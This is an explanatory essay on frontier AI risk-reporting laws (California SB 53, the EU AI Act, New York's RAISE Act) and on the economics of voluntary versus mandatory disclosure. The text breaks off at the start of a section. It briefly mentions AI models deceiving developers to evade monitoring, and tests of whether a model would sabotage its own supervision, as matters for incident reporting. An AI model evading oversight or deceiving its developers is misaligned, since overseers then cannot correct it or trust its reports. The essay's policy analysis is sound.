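# Laws that require frontier AI developers to report risks, and why voluntary disclosure falls short

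## What risk reporting is and how a government can require it

In AI governance, risk reporting means that a company developing AI models tells a government, the public or both what dangerous things its models can do, what it does to prevent harm and what has gone wrong. Companies began doing this voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act has required parts of it since August 2025, California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. All three laws single out the few companies that train the most capable models, so anyone drafting such a law must first define which companies those are.

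### Frontier models and training computation

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, named eight examples for March 2025, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3. Newer models are now much more capable than all eight. Because a list of names would go out of date too quickly for a statute, legislators define frontier models by the number of arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations or FLOP, that the developer's computers perform during training.

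A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the number of operations used to train a model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of California's law, which sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that EU law presumes a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, though its provider can argue otherwise. Most of California's reporting duties also depend on revenue. They apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

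*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, argues that training computation is a useful proxy for what a model can do, because more computation has generally brought more capability and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts. Outsiders, such as the firm that rents out the chips, can check the figure. Computation also tracks cost, so a threshold based on it leaves out small companies.

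There are two ways to do the sum. The first works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training computation, N the number of chips, L the length of training in seconds, H the most operations one chip can perform per second, and U the share of that maximum which the chips achieve in practice. The second works from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. The six comes from adding two steps of training. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

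Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens. The second formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A more detailed calculation that Erben and colleagues report gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the formula is off by about 6 per cent. The hardware formula gives a consistent result. Meta used 16,384 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second, and at 40 per cent utilisation they would need some 67 days to do that much work. The model is well over the European threshold and well under the Californian one. To reach the Californian threshold of 10^26, the same chips would have to run for almost six months.

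Lawmakers choose which computation to count. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on the AI Act, also counts the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded samples. It excludes safety testing and failed experiments, and it accepts an estimate within 30 per cent. It also excludes the computation behind a larger "parent" model used to train a smaller one, so a strong model can fall below the threshold if its parent was strong enough. Erben and colleagues concede that the link between training computation and capability has weakened, partly because newer models gain a good deal from the computation they use while answering, but they still consider training computation the best measure available before release.

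For now, California's threshold covers a manageable number of models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would have done so by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

### What the developer knows and outsiders do not

These counts are estimates because many developers do not publish the figures. For several models, Epoch AI had so little information that it inferred training computation from scores on standard tests. As a result, an outsider may not even be able to tell whether a reporting law applies.

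The gap is wider for test results. In September 2026 Anthropic published its findings on its model Claude Mythos 5.1. It judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon, a level the company labels CB-1. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, the next level, CB-2. The company gave direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations, and released another model, Claude Fable 5.1, with biological safeguards it had used before.

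Nobody could have learned this by using the public product, because its safeguards block dangerous answers and the risk shows only when testers remove them. Anthropic wrote that the earlier Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Outside experts can criticise such a judgement once they have seen it. The group MCNAIR reviewed the Mythos 5.1 finding and urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and to conduct independent risk assessments. But the reviewers could not be certain which automated test the company had added most recently, so they qualified their statement with "to our knowledge".

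Governments are in a similar position. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that regulators have often been caught off guard, and that early drafts of the EU AI Act did not address general-purpose models.

### The four kinds of report

Developers produce four kinds of documents, either voluntarily or because a law requires them. California's statute covers all four, so its deadlines serve as examples here.

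A safety framework is a developer's standing document on how it assesses and reduces severe risks. In this document, which comes before any particular model, the company states which capabilities it would consider dangerous, how it will test for them, what protections it will add if it finds them, and how it guards its model weights (the parameters, which anyone who steals them can run). California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days along with a justification. The readers are regulators, researchers and rival developers, who can compare what the company did with what it had committed to do. A regulator can use this comparison to decide whether the company acted improperly.

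The model report covers one model and is due at or before release. Companies often call it a system card, and the Mythos 5.1 findings come from one. A large developer in California must use the report to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and state how much outside evaluators took part. This report has the widest readership because it helps businesses decide whether to build on the model and researchers judge whether to trust the safeguards. It also makes the company decide more carefully whether to release the model, because someone has to write down the reasons.

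Neither document has to reveal anything about a model that the developer has not released. But developers use their most advanced models internally, for research and programming, before releasing them or without ever doing so. The internal-use summary is therefore a confidential report to government on the risks of that use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. In California, developers send it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The statute gives that office no power to halt anything, so the office can use the summary only to decide whether to ask further questions, plan for an emergency or seek new legislation.

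Developers must file an incident report within a fixed time after something goes wrong. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). Reportable incidents include a theft of model weights that leads to injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. The report is read first by an official who may have to respond that day, and later by people looking for patterns across incidents.

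### Publication and confidential filing

A developer can publish a report or file it confidentially with a government body, and the choice affects what the report can contain. Publication lets anyone check the company's reasoning, so scrutiny does not depend on a single agency having the staff or the will to read the report closely. But it also reveals information to competitors and to people who would misuse it. California therefore lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify the redactions, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

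A confidential filing can include details that a public one leaves out, but it is useful only if the recipient can understand the material, keep it secure and act on it. In California, the incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The statute doesn't require one for the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn anything from them.

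The two routes can also work in sequence. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They then warned the public and advised moving to newer encryption standards, but withheld their methods, which could have helped attackers. As a result, outsiders cannot check the companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat.

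### The legal forms a requirement can take

A government can require such reports through several legal forms. The most solid is a statute, a law that a legislature passes. It binds every company that fits its definitions and can carry its own penalties. One such statute, SB 53, took almost nine months from introduction in January 2025 to enactment.

An agency regulation adds detail to a statute, within the limits the statute sets. In the United States, an agency must usually publish a draft and consider comments before the rule becomes binding. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services a small power of this type. The office may designate a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as California's, and developers may then follow that rule instead.

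An executive order is faster, since a president can sign one in a day. But it can impose duties on private companies only under a power that Congress has already granted by statute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act. It called for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training activities, who held the model weights, and the results of safety tests. Kolt and colleagues noted that the order did not specify precisely what the reports had to contain.

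Officials can also write to one company and demand particular information. In American law, this demand is often a subpoena, which the company can challenge in court and the court can enforce. The European Commission has a comparable power to request information from providers of general-purpose models. These demands can be very precise, but officials have to know what to ask for.

The last form makes reporting a condition of something the company wants. A government that buys AI services can write a reporting duty into the contract, but the duty binds only companies that want the government's business. A licence condition applies to more companies, because none may carry on the licensed activity without a licence, but a legislature normally has to create the licensing scheme first.

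A voluntary commitment differs from all of these because the company can narrow, delay or drop it, and no official can make the company keep it. California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already published safety frameworks, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of such commitments into enforceable accountability. A large developer still writes its own framework, but the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow it, which gives companies a reason to promise little.

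### Five questions to ask of any instrument

These forms differ in ways that matter more than their names, and five questions bring the differences out.

1. Who can impose it? A state legislature, Congress, a president and an agency each have different powers, and a plan that needs Congress is no use to a governor.
2. How fast? The date on which a duty begins can differ from the date on which anyone can enforce it. The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026.
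3. What can it demand? Some powers reach only documents that already exist. Others can make a company run new tests, or report on models it has never released.
4. What happens to a company that refuses? In California the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. In the EU it is up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks €300 million.
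5. How easily can the next government undo it? A new president can revoke an order as quickly as the last one signed it, and Executive Order 14110 is no longer in force for that reason. Repealing a statute takes another vote of the legislature. A state statute has a further weakness, since Congress can displace it with federal law, and SB 53 itself provides that it gives way where that happens.

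## Why a developer that discloses risks alone can lose by it

Governments need these instruments largely because a developer often doesn't gain by publishing bad news about its own models. Whether it gains depends a good deal on what its rivals publish, as a two-player game shows.

### A game with two developers

Developers A and B compete for the same customers, and each has a worrying result from a private test of its newest model. Each must choose whether to publish its result, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives each developer an invented score for each outcome, which combines sales, investment and any benefit from a safer industry.

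| | B publishes | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes** | A scores 6, B scores 6 | A scores 2, B scores 7 |
| **A stays silent** | A scores 7, B scores 2 | A scores 4, B scores 4 |

If developer B publishes its risks, developer A scores 6 by publishing and 7 by staying silent, because worried customers leave B for A. If B stays silent, A scores 2 by publishing and 4 by staying silent. A therefore does better by staying silent whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both stay silent and score 4, although each would have scored 6 if both had published. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the simplest form of collective-action problem.

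Developers face a dilemma only if they do better when both disclose than when both stay silent, and that may not be true of real companies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two unsafe players score 2 each per round and two safe players score 1 each, so in any single round both do better if both are unsafe. A dilemma appears only over the whole race, because unsafe players run a growing risk of losing everything. Two safe players expect 59 points in total. Two unsafe players expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so two safe players do better once the risk of disaster passes about 13 per cent. Disclosure could work the same way. If two silent developers did better than two candid ones, neither would want a reporting law, and a government would have to justify one by its benefit to everyone else.

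Now suppose the law requires publication. Officials catch a silent developer with probability p and fine it F, so silence costs pF on average. If B publishes, A prefers to publish once pF exceeds 1. If B stays silent, pF has to exceed 2. Publishing is therefore the better choice whatever B does only if

pF > 2

If officials catch one in four silent developers, the fine F must exceed 8 to deter silence. That is more than the highest score possible in this game, even though a developer never gains more than 2 by staying silent. If officials caught half of them, a fine just above 4 would be enough.

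Rivals that deal with each other repeatedly can have reason to disclose risks even without a law. Suppose each developer publishes its results as long as the other does, and stops for good once the other hides one. Hiding a result then gains 1 today and loses 2 in every later round, so a developer does better by disclosing if it values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But this only works if each developer notices when the other hides a result, which is easy to miss if nobody outside knew of the test. Repetition also doesn't rule out the outcome in which both stay silent. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms deciding how fast to develop AI, and finds that patience, greater hazard and faster safety progress all favour restraint. But in the version where hazard rises in a straight line, racing remains an equilibrium (an outcome that neither firm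 can improve on alone) even when safety work advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

### When each would publish if the other did

Change one number. Let joint publication pay 8 each, perhaps because customers buy more from an industry that reports openly. If B publishes, A now does better by publishing too, with 8 against 7. If B stays silent, A still does better by staying silent, with 4 against 2. Both outcomes are stable, and A's choice turns on what it expects of B. Writing r for the probability that B publishes, A should publish when

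8r + 2(1 − r) > 7r + 4(1 − r)

which works out as r greater than two-thirds.

This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which much smaller penalties are enough to get developers to disclose. Without a fine, each developer must be two-thirds confident that the other will disclose before it is worth disclosing too. An expected fine of 0.5 lowers that threshold to one-half, and an expected fine of 1 lowers it to one-third. A rule with no fine would work if each developer firmly believed that the other would comply, so a fixed deadline or an outside auditor could help more than a heavy penalty.

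*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. Disclosing risks has elements of both. Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* quotes Anthropic, explaining why it dropped a safety guarantee, as seeing little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company in a stag hunt could say this sincerely and disclose once its competitors did. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same thing and stay silent even after they had published. The way to tell the two apart is to watch what a company does once its rivals have disclosed.

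### What a developer loses by publishing

The scores hide several separate losses, which call for different remedies.

Most obviously, a developer that discloses risks alone can lose customers and investors. Lawfare argues that a company that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may then lose the investors who pay for the next model's computing. A frank report can have the same effect if a buyer reads it and goes to a rival that has published nothing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on how much they publish, gave them 32 per cent for information on risks, less than for information on capabilities, where test results help to sell the model.

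Disclosing a danger can also help to sell a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". If customers take such a warning as proof of the model's ability, the developer that publishes alone scores more than 2. But disclosure can only help sales in this way when the danger comes from the model's skill, and a finding that a model deceives the people supervising it would not help to sell it.

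Publishing a risk can also prompt a rival to speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verifiable evidence of a danger. Publishing the evidence lets defenders take precautions and gives a rival a reason to be careful. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the rival also infers that the laboratory probably has a technical lead, and may speed up. A laboratory with a valuable lead loses the most from this, so it publishes less often. In Ding's worked example, 18 per cent of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28 per cent of less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after 61 per cent of the warnings.

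Ding chose those numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data. The model's remedy is to add a confidential channel to defenders alongside the public one. The rival then speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings, 31 per cent of advanced laboratories report through one channel or the other, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much as with the public channel alone.

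Evidence from medical devices confirms that companies act on each other's bad news, but the device makers pulled back, whereas Ding's rival speeds up. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration released six million reports of adverse events that it had withheld. Kao and Cunningham (2026), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, found that innovation in the affected markets then fell by 17 per cent, mainly because firms responded to information about competitors' products.

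Disclosing risks can also expose a developer to lawsuits, because a written record of a known danger is useful to anyone who later sues over it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that, where no law requires documentation, developers have a perverse incentive to suppress records of danger. It notes that companies have lost cases because of risks they discussed internally, and its examples include *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, the litigation over the Ford Pinto. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested a safe harbour, a rule that protects a reporting company from some legal consequences of what it reports. This would make disclosure less legally risky, but if it went too far it would also take away a victim's best evidence.

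Some of these losses may be smaller than developers fear. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that a company can protect its working methods by publishing only a high-level summary and giving the details to trusted outsiders. Anthropic did this when it shared internal material with METR, a group that evaluates AI models. But if a stress test shows weak safeguards, the result itself is embarrassing, and any honest summary of it would harm the company.

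The last reason for a laboratory to stay silent is that most of the benefit of publishing goes to others. This would be true even if publishing led to no lost sales or lawsuits. In Ding's example, a warning cuts the chance of an industry-wide accident by three percentage points. The laboratory would lose 25 in such an accident and its rival would lose 100, so the warning is worth 0.75 to the laboratory and 3 to the rival, not counting the benefit to the public. A laboratory that considers only its own benefit will therefore publish too rarely.

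### Why silence might not last

However, two 1981 papers in economic theory, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom, showed that under certain conditions every firm will disclose voluntarily, because customers assume the worst of any firm that doesn't. Economists call this unraveling.

Suppose four developers each test their model for safety, and the models score 80, 60, 40 and 20 out of 100. Customers know the four scores but not which developer got which. They pay in proportion to the safety they expect.

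1. If nobody publishes, customers treat every model as a 50, which is the average. The developers with 80 and 60 deserve better than that, so they publish.
2. Customers now know that the two silent developers average 30. The developer with 40 publishes.
3. One silent developer is left, and customers know it has the 20. It gains nothing by staying silent.

*Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information* (Golding, 1982) goes through the same steps for quality that ranges continuously from 0 to 1. Firms with quality above 1/2 disclose first, then those above 1/4, then those above 1/8, until only the worst product has no label.

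If frontier AI worked like this, a law requiring publication would add nothing. Anyone who favours such a law should therefore be able to say which of the result's conditions fails. *How Enforcement Affects Disclosure* (Franke and Simons, 2022) lists three: disclosure must cost nothing, every firm must hold relevant information, and firms must correctly anticipate how others will react. The basic model also assumes that firms tell the truth when they disclose.

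### Where the conditions fail

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that firms may withhold some results when disclosure has a cost. Suppose each of the four developers loses 15 points by publishing, through staff time, legal advice and secrets given away. The developer with 80 still publishes. The other three then average 40, so the developer with 60 also publishes, because it keeps 45. The developer with 40 would keep only 25 by publishing, while the two that remain silent average 30, so it stays silent, as does the one with 20. Customers can no longer treat silence as proof of the worst result, because a silent developer may have a middling result that was not worth publishing.

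How much a developer loses by disclosing risks depends on the competition. Darrough (1993) points out that some firms gain by sharing information with rivals and others by hiding it, and that a mandate matters only where firms would have hidden it. Levin, Peck and Ye (2009) found that two firms would disclose more as a cartel than as competitors. In Hotz and Xiao's model, a firm with a good product may stay silent even when disclosure is free, because better-informed customers become more sensitive to price and the resulting price war lowers every firm's profits.

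In 1985, Ronald Dye removed a different condition, that customers know the firm has something to disclose. Suppose the cost is zero again, but there is a fifth developer that never ran the test, and customers would rate it at 50 if they knew this. The developer with 20 can now stay silent too, because customers can't tell the two apart and rate both at 35. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes such firms as benefiting from being mistaken for ones that don't know their own risk.

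It takes surprisingly few uninformed firms to produce this effect. In Golding's model quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a share u of tests are inconclusive. Solving his equilibrium condition gives the quality T below which firms hide what they know:

T = √u ÷ (1 + √u)

Firms hide the worst third of the results they have if a quarter of tests are inconclusive, and still hide the worst sixth if only 4 per cent are.

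This condition does not hold for frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders often lack the results of internal tests. A customer who sees no result for a particular danger can't tell whether the developer found something bad or never looked. Even a law that only made developers list the tests they had run would therefore put pressure on them to publish the results.

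Customers' guesses also complicate the rule that pF must exceed 2, because enforcement changes what customers infer from a firm's silence. Franke and Simons model a law that requires firms to disclose bad results, where officials catch only some violators. When enforcement gets tougher, more of the worst firms comply, customers think better of the firms that are still silent, and some middling firms stop volunteering their results. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) similarly finds that firms disclose less good news when they risk being sued for hiding bad news. In the model in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017), higher damages or a better chance of detection can even make sellers disclose less. A government that wants full reports should therefore require both good and bad results, rather than count on companies to volunteer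 the good ones.

The third failure is the most serious for AI. Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer showed in 2000 that when one firm's disclosure also informs people about other firms, each firm ignores that wider value, and the market often produces the wrong amount of information. They found that requiring a minimum amount of disclosure helps only in some cases. Severe AI risks widen the gap between what disclosure is worth to the firm and what it is worth to others. Unraveling works because customers pay less for a product that might hurt them, but most of the people at risk from AI are not customers, so they can't respond to a developer's silence by refusing to buy. A company that buys a model to write software is not much more likely to suffer if the model could help somebody make a pathogen, so it has little reason to pay less when the developer says nothing about pathogens.

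### A duty to report can discourage testing

The argument so far assumes that developers already have test results, but they must first choose to run the tests. The strongest objection to mandatory disclosure is that it may discourage them from testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) put this as a paradox in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose".

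Suppose customers rate an untested model at 50, and a test would show either 80 or 20, with equal chances. If the developer may keep the result to itself, half the time it publishes an 80. The other half it stays silent, and customers still rate the model at about 50, as long as few other developers test. The model's rating averages 65, so the developer would pay up to 15 for the test. If the law makes the developer publish whatever it finds, the rating averages 50, the same as without testing, so the developer won't pay anything for the test.

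Polinsky and Shavell prove a more general version. In their model, a firm benefits from testing even under a mandate, because knowing the risk helps it set a better price. But it always gains more from testing when it may stay silent about the results. This is partly because every silent firm comes under suspicion under the voluntary rule, even if it never tested, and testing gives it a way to escape that suspicion. Either rule can be better for society, since the mandate makes known risks public but the voluntary rule leads firms to discover more of them.

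Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives sellers an incentive to investigate more than is worthwhile, and that sellers should be required to disclose. The objection may also fail against reporting laws for AI. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the extra testing under a voluntary rule helps the public because firms publish the extra good news. But governments preparing for a catastrophe mostly need the bad news, which firms withhold under a voluntary rule.

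But their model leaves out the fact that a developer can repair a danger it has found, which matters a great deal in AI. A company that tests in secret may also fix the fault in secret, while one that avoids the test will release its AI model with the fault still in it.

The objection is stronger because developers have suspicions before they test. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2020) shows that mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome when an owner knows more than the buyer before investigating. An engineer who has watched a model in training may have a fair idea of what a formal test would find. The developer then has most reason to avoid the tests most likely to reveal a danger.

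A mandate would probably discourage testing for some dangers more than others. A developer wants to know how well its model finds flaws in software, because customers pay for that skill, and the same tests show how well the model could help a hacker. A test of whether the model would sabotage its own supervision has no such commercial use, so a developer loses little by dropping it.

Polinsky and Shavell identify one case, strict liability, in which it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers expect full compensation, so they don't need to know the risk, and the firm has its own reasons to find out. But this holds only if the firm can pay, and no developer could compensate the victims of a large enough catastrophe. Liability alone would therefore leave a developer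 with too little reason to investigate the risks.

### Adding a duty to test

In theory, a law could solve this problem by requiring the tests as well as the report. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly regulate how firms gather information, it should make them disclose all of it.

Safety rules cover only the dangers that regulators thought of. US regulations require bicycle makers to test the brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test their mattresses against a flame for 30 minutes, but don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic. This is a bigger problem for frontier models than for mattresses, because the models' abilities change from one release to the next.

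A compulsory test can also cost more than it is worth. Golding gives an example in which a firm can choose a better production process, and one test in four is inconclusive. Without a mandate, no firm improves its product, because too little of the benefit comes back to it in a higher price. If the government makes every firm test, customers expect to see results, and improving the product becomes profitable. If the test costs 13/64, society gains 1/32 per firm after all costs, but if it costs 16/64, society loses 1/64 per firm.

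The gain comes from better products, and it disappears if the tests are expensive enough. This is a reason to concentrate compulsory AI tests on the few dangers where better safeguards would be worth the most.

Letting developers choose their own tests avoids relying on a regulator who may know too little to choose well, but it also lets developers set a low standard. *Test Design*, an economic analysis of certification, finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a planner could do better by raising the standard. California's law has this weakness, because large developers write their own frameworks and can fill them with tests they expect to pass.

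A regulator could also watch the testing, so that companies can't hide the results. Whether this helps depends partly on what the company already knows. Wong, Yang and Zhukov (2024), in *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains*, study a firm that can investigate harm done by its supplier. If the firm doesn't yet know about the harm, the market learns most when the firm may investigate in private and choose what to disclose. If it already knows, visible investigation and compulsory disclosure can inform the market better. Herresthal finds that when a developer and a decision-maker disagree strongly enough about acceptable risk, hidden testing can leave both better off than observed testing. When they disagree less, hidden testing can leave the decision-maker worse off.

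The duty to test is therefore a partial answer. It works best for dangers that developers and regulators already know how to measure, such as help with known biological weapons, because a regulator can specify a useful test and a company has few excuses for ignorance. For dangers nobody has described yet, where the duty is weakest, the law has to rely on developers' curiosity. Requiring them to publish every awkward finding at once would discourage them from looking. Confidential reporting of early results, with time to investigate and fix problems before publication, would discourage them less without letting them bury what they found.

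### What a mandate can and cannot change

A mandate helps most with relative disadvantage. If the law binds both developers and both expect it to work, A no longer has to worry about being the only one to publish and scoring 2. A's customers may still dislike what they read, but they can't switch to a rival that doesn't disclose its risks.

A mandate can also make reports comparable. A developer that publishes a failure rate of 5 per cent looks worse than a rival that publishes nothing, but better than one that publishes 10 per cent on the same test. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that standardised disclosures would let insurers, auditors and large buyers reward lower risk. Companies could agree on common tests without a law, but a company that expects to do badly on a test has a strong incentive to insist on a different one.

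Even when the law requires every developer to report, staff still have to run the tests and write the reports, and a plaintiff can still quote those reports unless the law provides a safe harbour. Rivals can still learn from published reports, and they may learn more than they would from voluntary warnings, because advanced laboratories can no longer opt out. In Ding's example, the rival would speed up after every compulsory public report. If all laboratories with a dangerous finding had to publish it, the chance of an accident would rise by 0.2 percentage points. If they all had to report it in confidence instead, and nothing leaked, the chance would fall by 0.4 points, even though a confidential report reaches fewer defenders.

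A mandate doesn't help against a firm it doesn't cover. Suppose the fine is large enough to make developer A disclose its risks, but developer B is outside the law's jurisdiction. B stays silent and scores 7, while A's score falls from 4 before the law to 2.

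## What developers have disclosed without being required to

The two-developer game predicts that a company with no legal duty to report will publish little that could hurt it. Since 2023 the leading developers have repeatedly promised governments that they would disclose more than that, and researchers have checked whether they did. On the whole, companies kept the promises that helped them sell models and did worse on the rest. But in 2026 several also published news that was plainly bad for them, which the simplest version of the game doesn't explain.

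### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect model weights, and share information about risks with governments and each other. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign US Government Commitment* (2023) describes another commitment, under which companies would publicly report their systems' "capabilities, limitations, and areas of appropriate and inappropriate use". AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

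In the academic study *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

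Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Even OpenAI got no credit for reporting its models' limitations or appropriate uses, although it had expressly promised to report both.

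The scores are better evidence about disclosure than about safety. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may guard its weights well but have good security reasons not to say how, and only the public-reporting commitment obliged companies to publish anything. Some high scores are also uninformative. Companies averaged 92 per cent on watermarking, but half of them made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. It is also impossible to tell what the companies would have done without the commitments.

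### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*. Each framework would set thresholds for intolerable risk, and a company that could not keep a model's risks below them would not develop or deploy that model. The number of signatories later grew to 20.

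Many of the promised frameworks were late or never delivered. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a framework. More than half had done so in 2025, so no earlier than the last weeks before the deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 signatories had published nothing, including the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai.

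The companies that did publish frameworks kept their promise, but their commitments are hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. That is a severe standard for an industry this young. The paper's more damaging finding, which doesn't depend on the scores, is that the commitments are so vague that an outsider has difficulty telling whether a company has kept them.

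The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that outside checks on compliance remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standardised audit exists. In terms of the game, the probability p of catching a violation and the fine are both close to zero, so a company loses little by publishing a framework and then departing from it.

### Transparency scores since 2023

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is the third in a series, and each edition has used 100 indicators on topics from training data to safety tests.

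| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Material already public | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports the companies submitted | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Submitted reports, plus the researchers' own search for six companies | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new method. Companies made information public for the first time on an average of 16.6 indicators, because the researchers had asked for it and were going to publish a ranking. The fall in 2025 also came partly from the researchers revising the indicators and adding companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But the new indicators alone are unlikely to explain why, between the last two editions, Amazon lost only 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some companies also stopped publishing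 information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025.

These scores fit neither theory. If unraveling worked, almost every developer would disclose almost everything, and if every developer were trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, none would score 95, as IBM did. The index notes that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, and suggests that big developers want to avoid a very low rank but have no incentive to reach a high one. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, so perhaps they disclose more because their customers ask for it. But IBM's models are not among the most capable, and it has fewer dangerous results to publish. Its openness is therefore weak evidence of whether a leading developer would publish such a result.

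### Commitments that depend on rivals

Two leading developers have written their competitors' conduct into their own safety frameworks.

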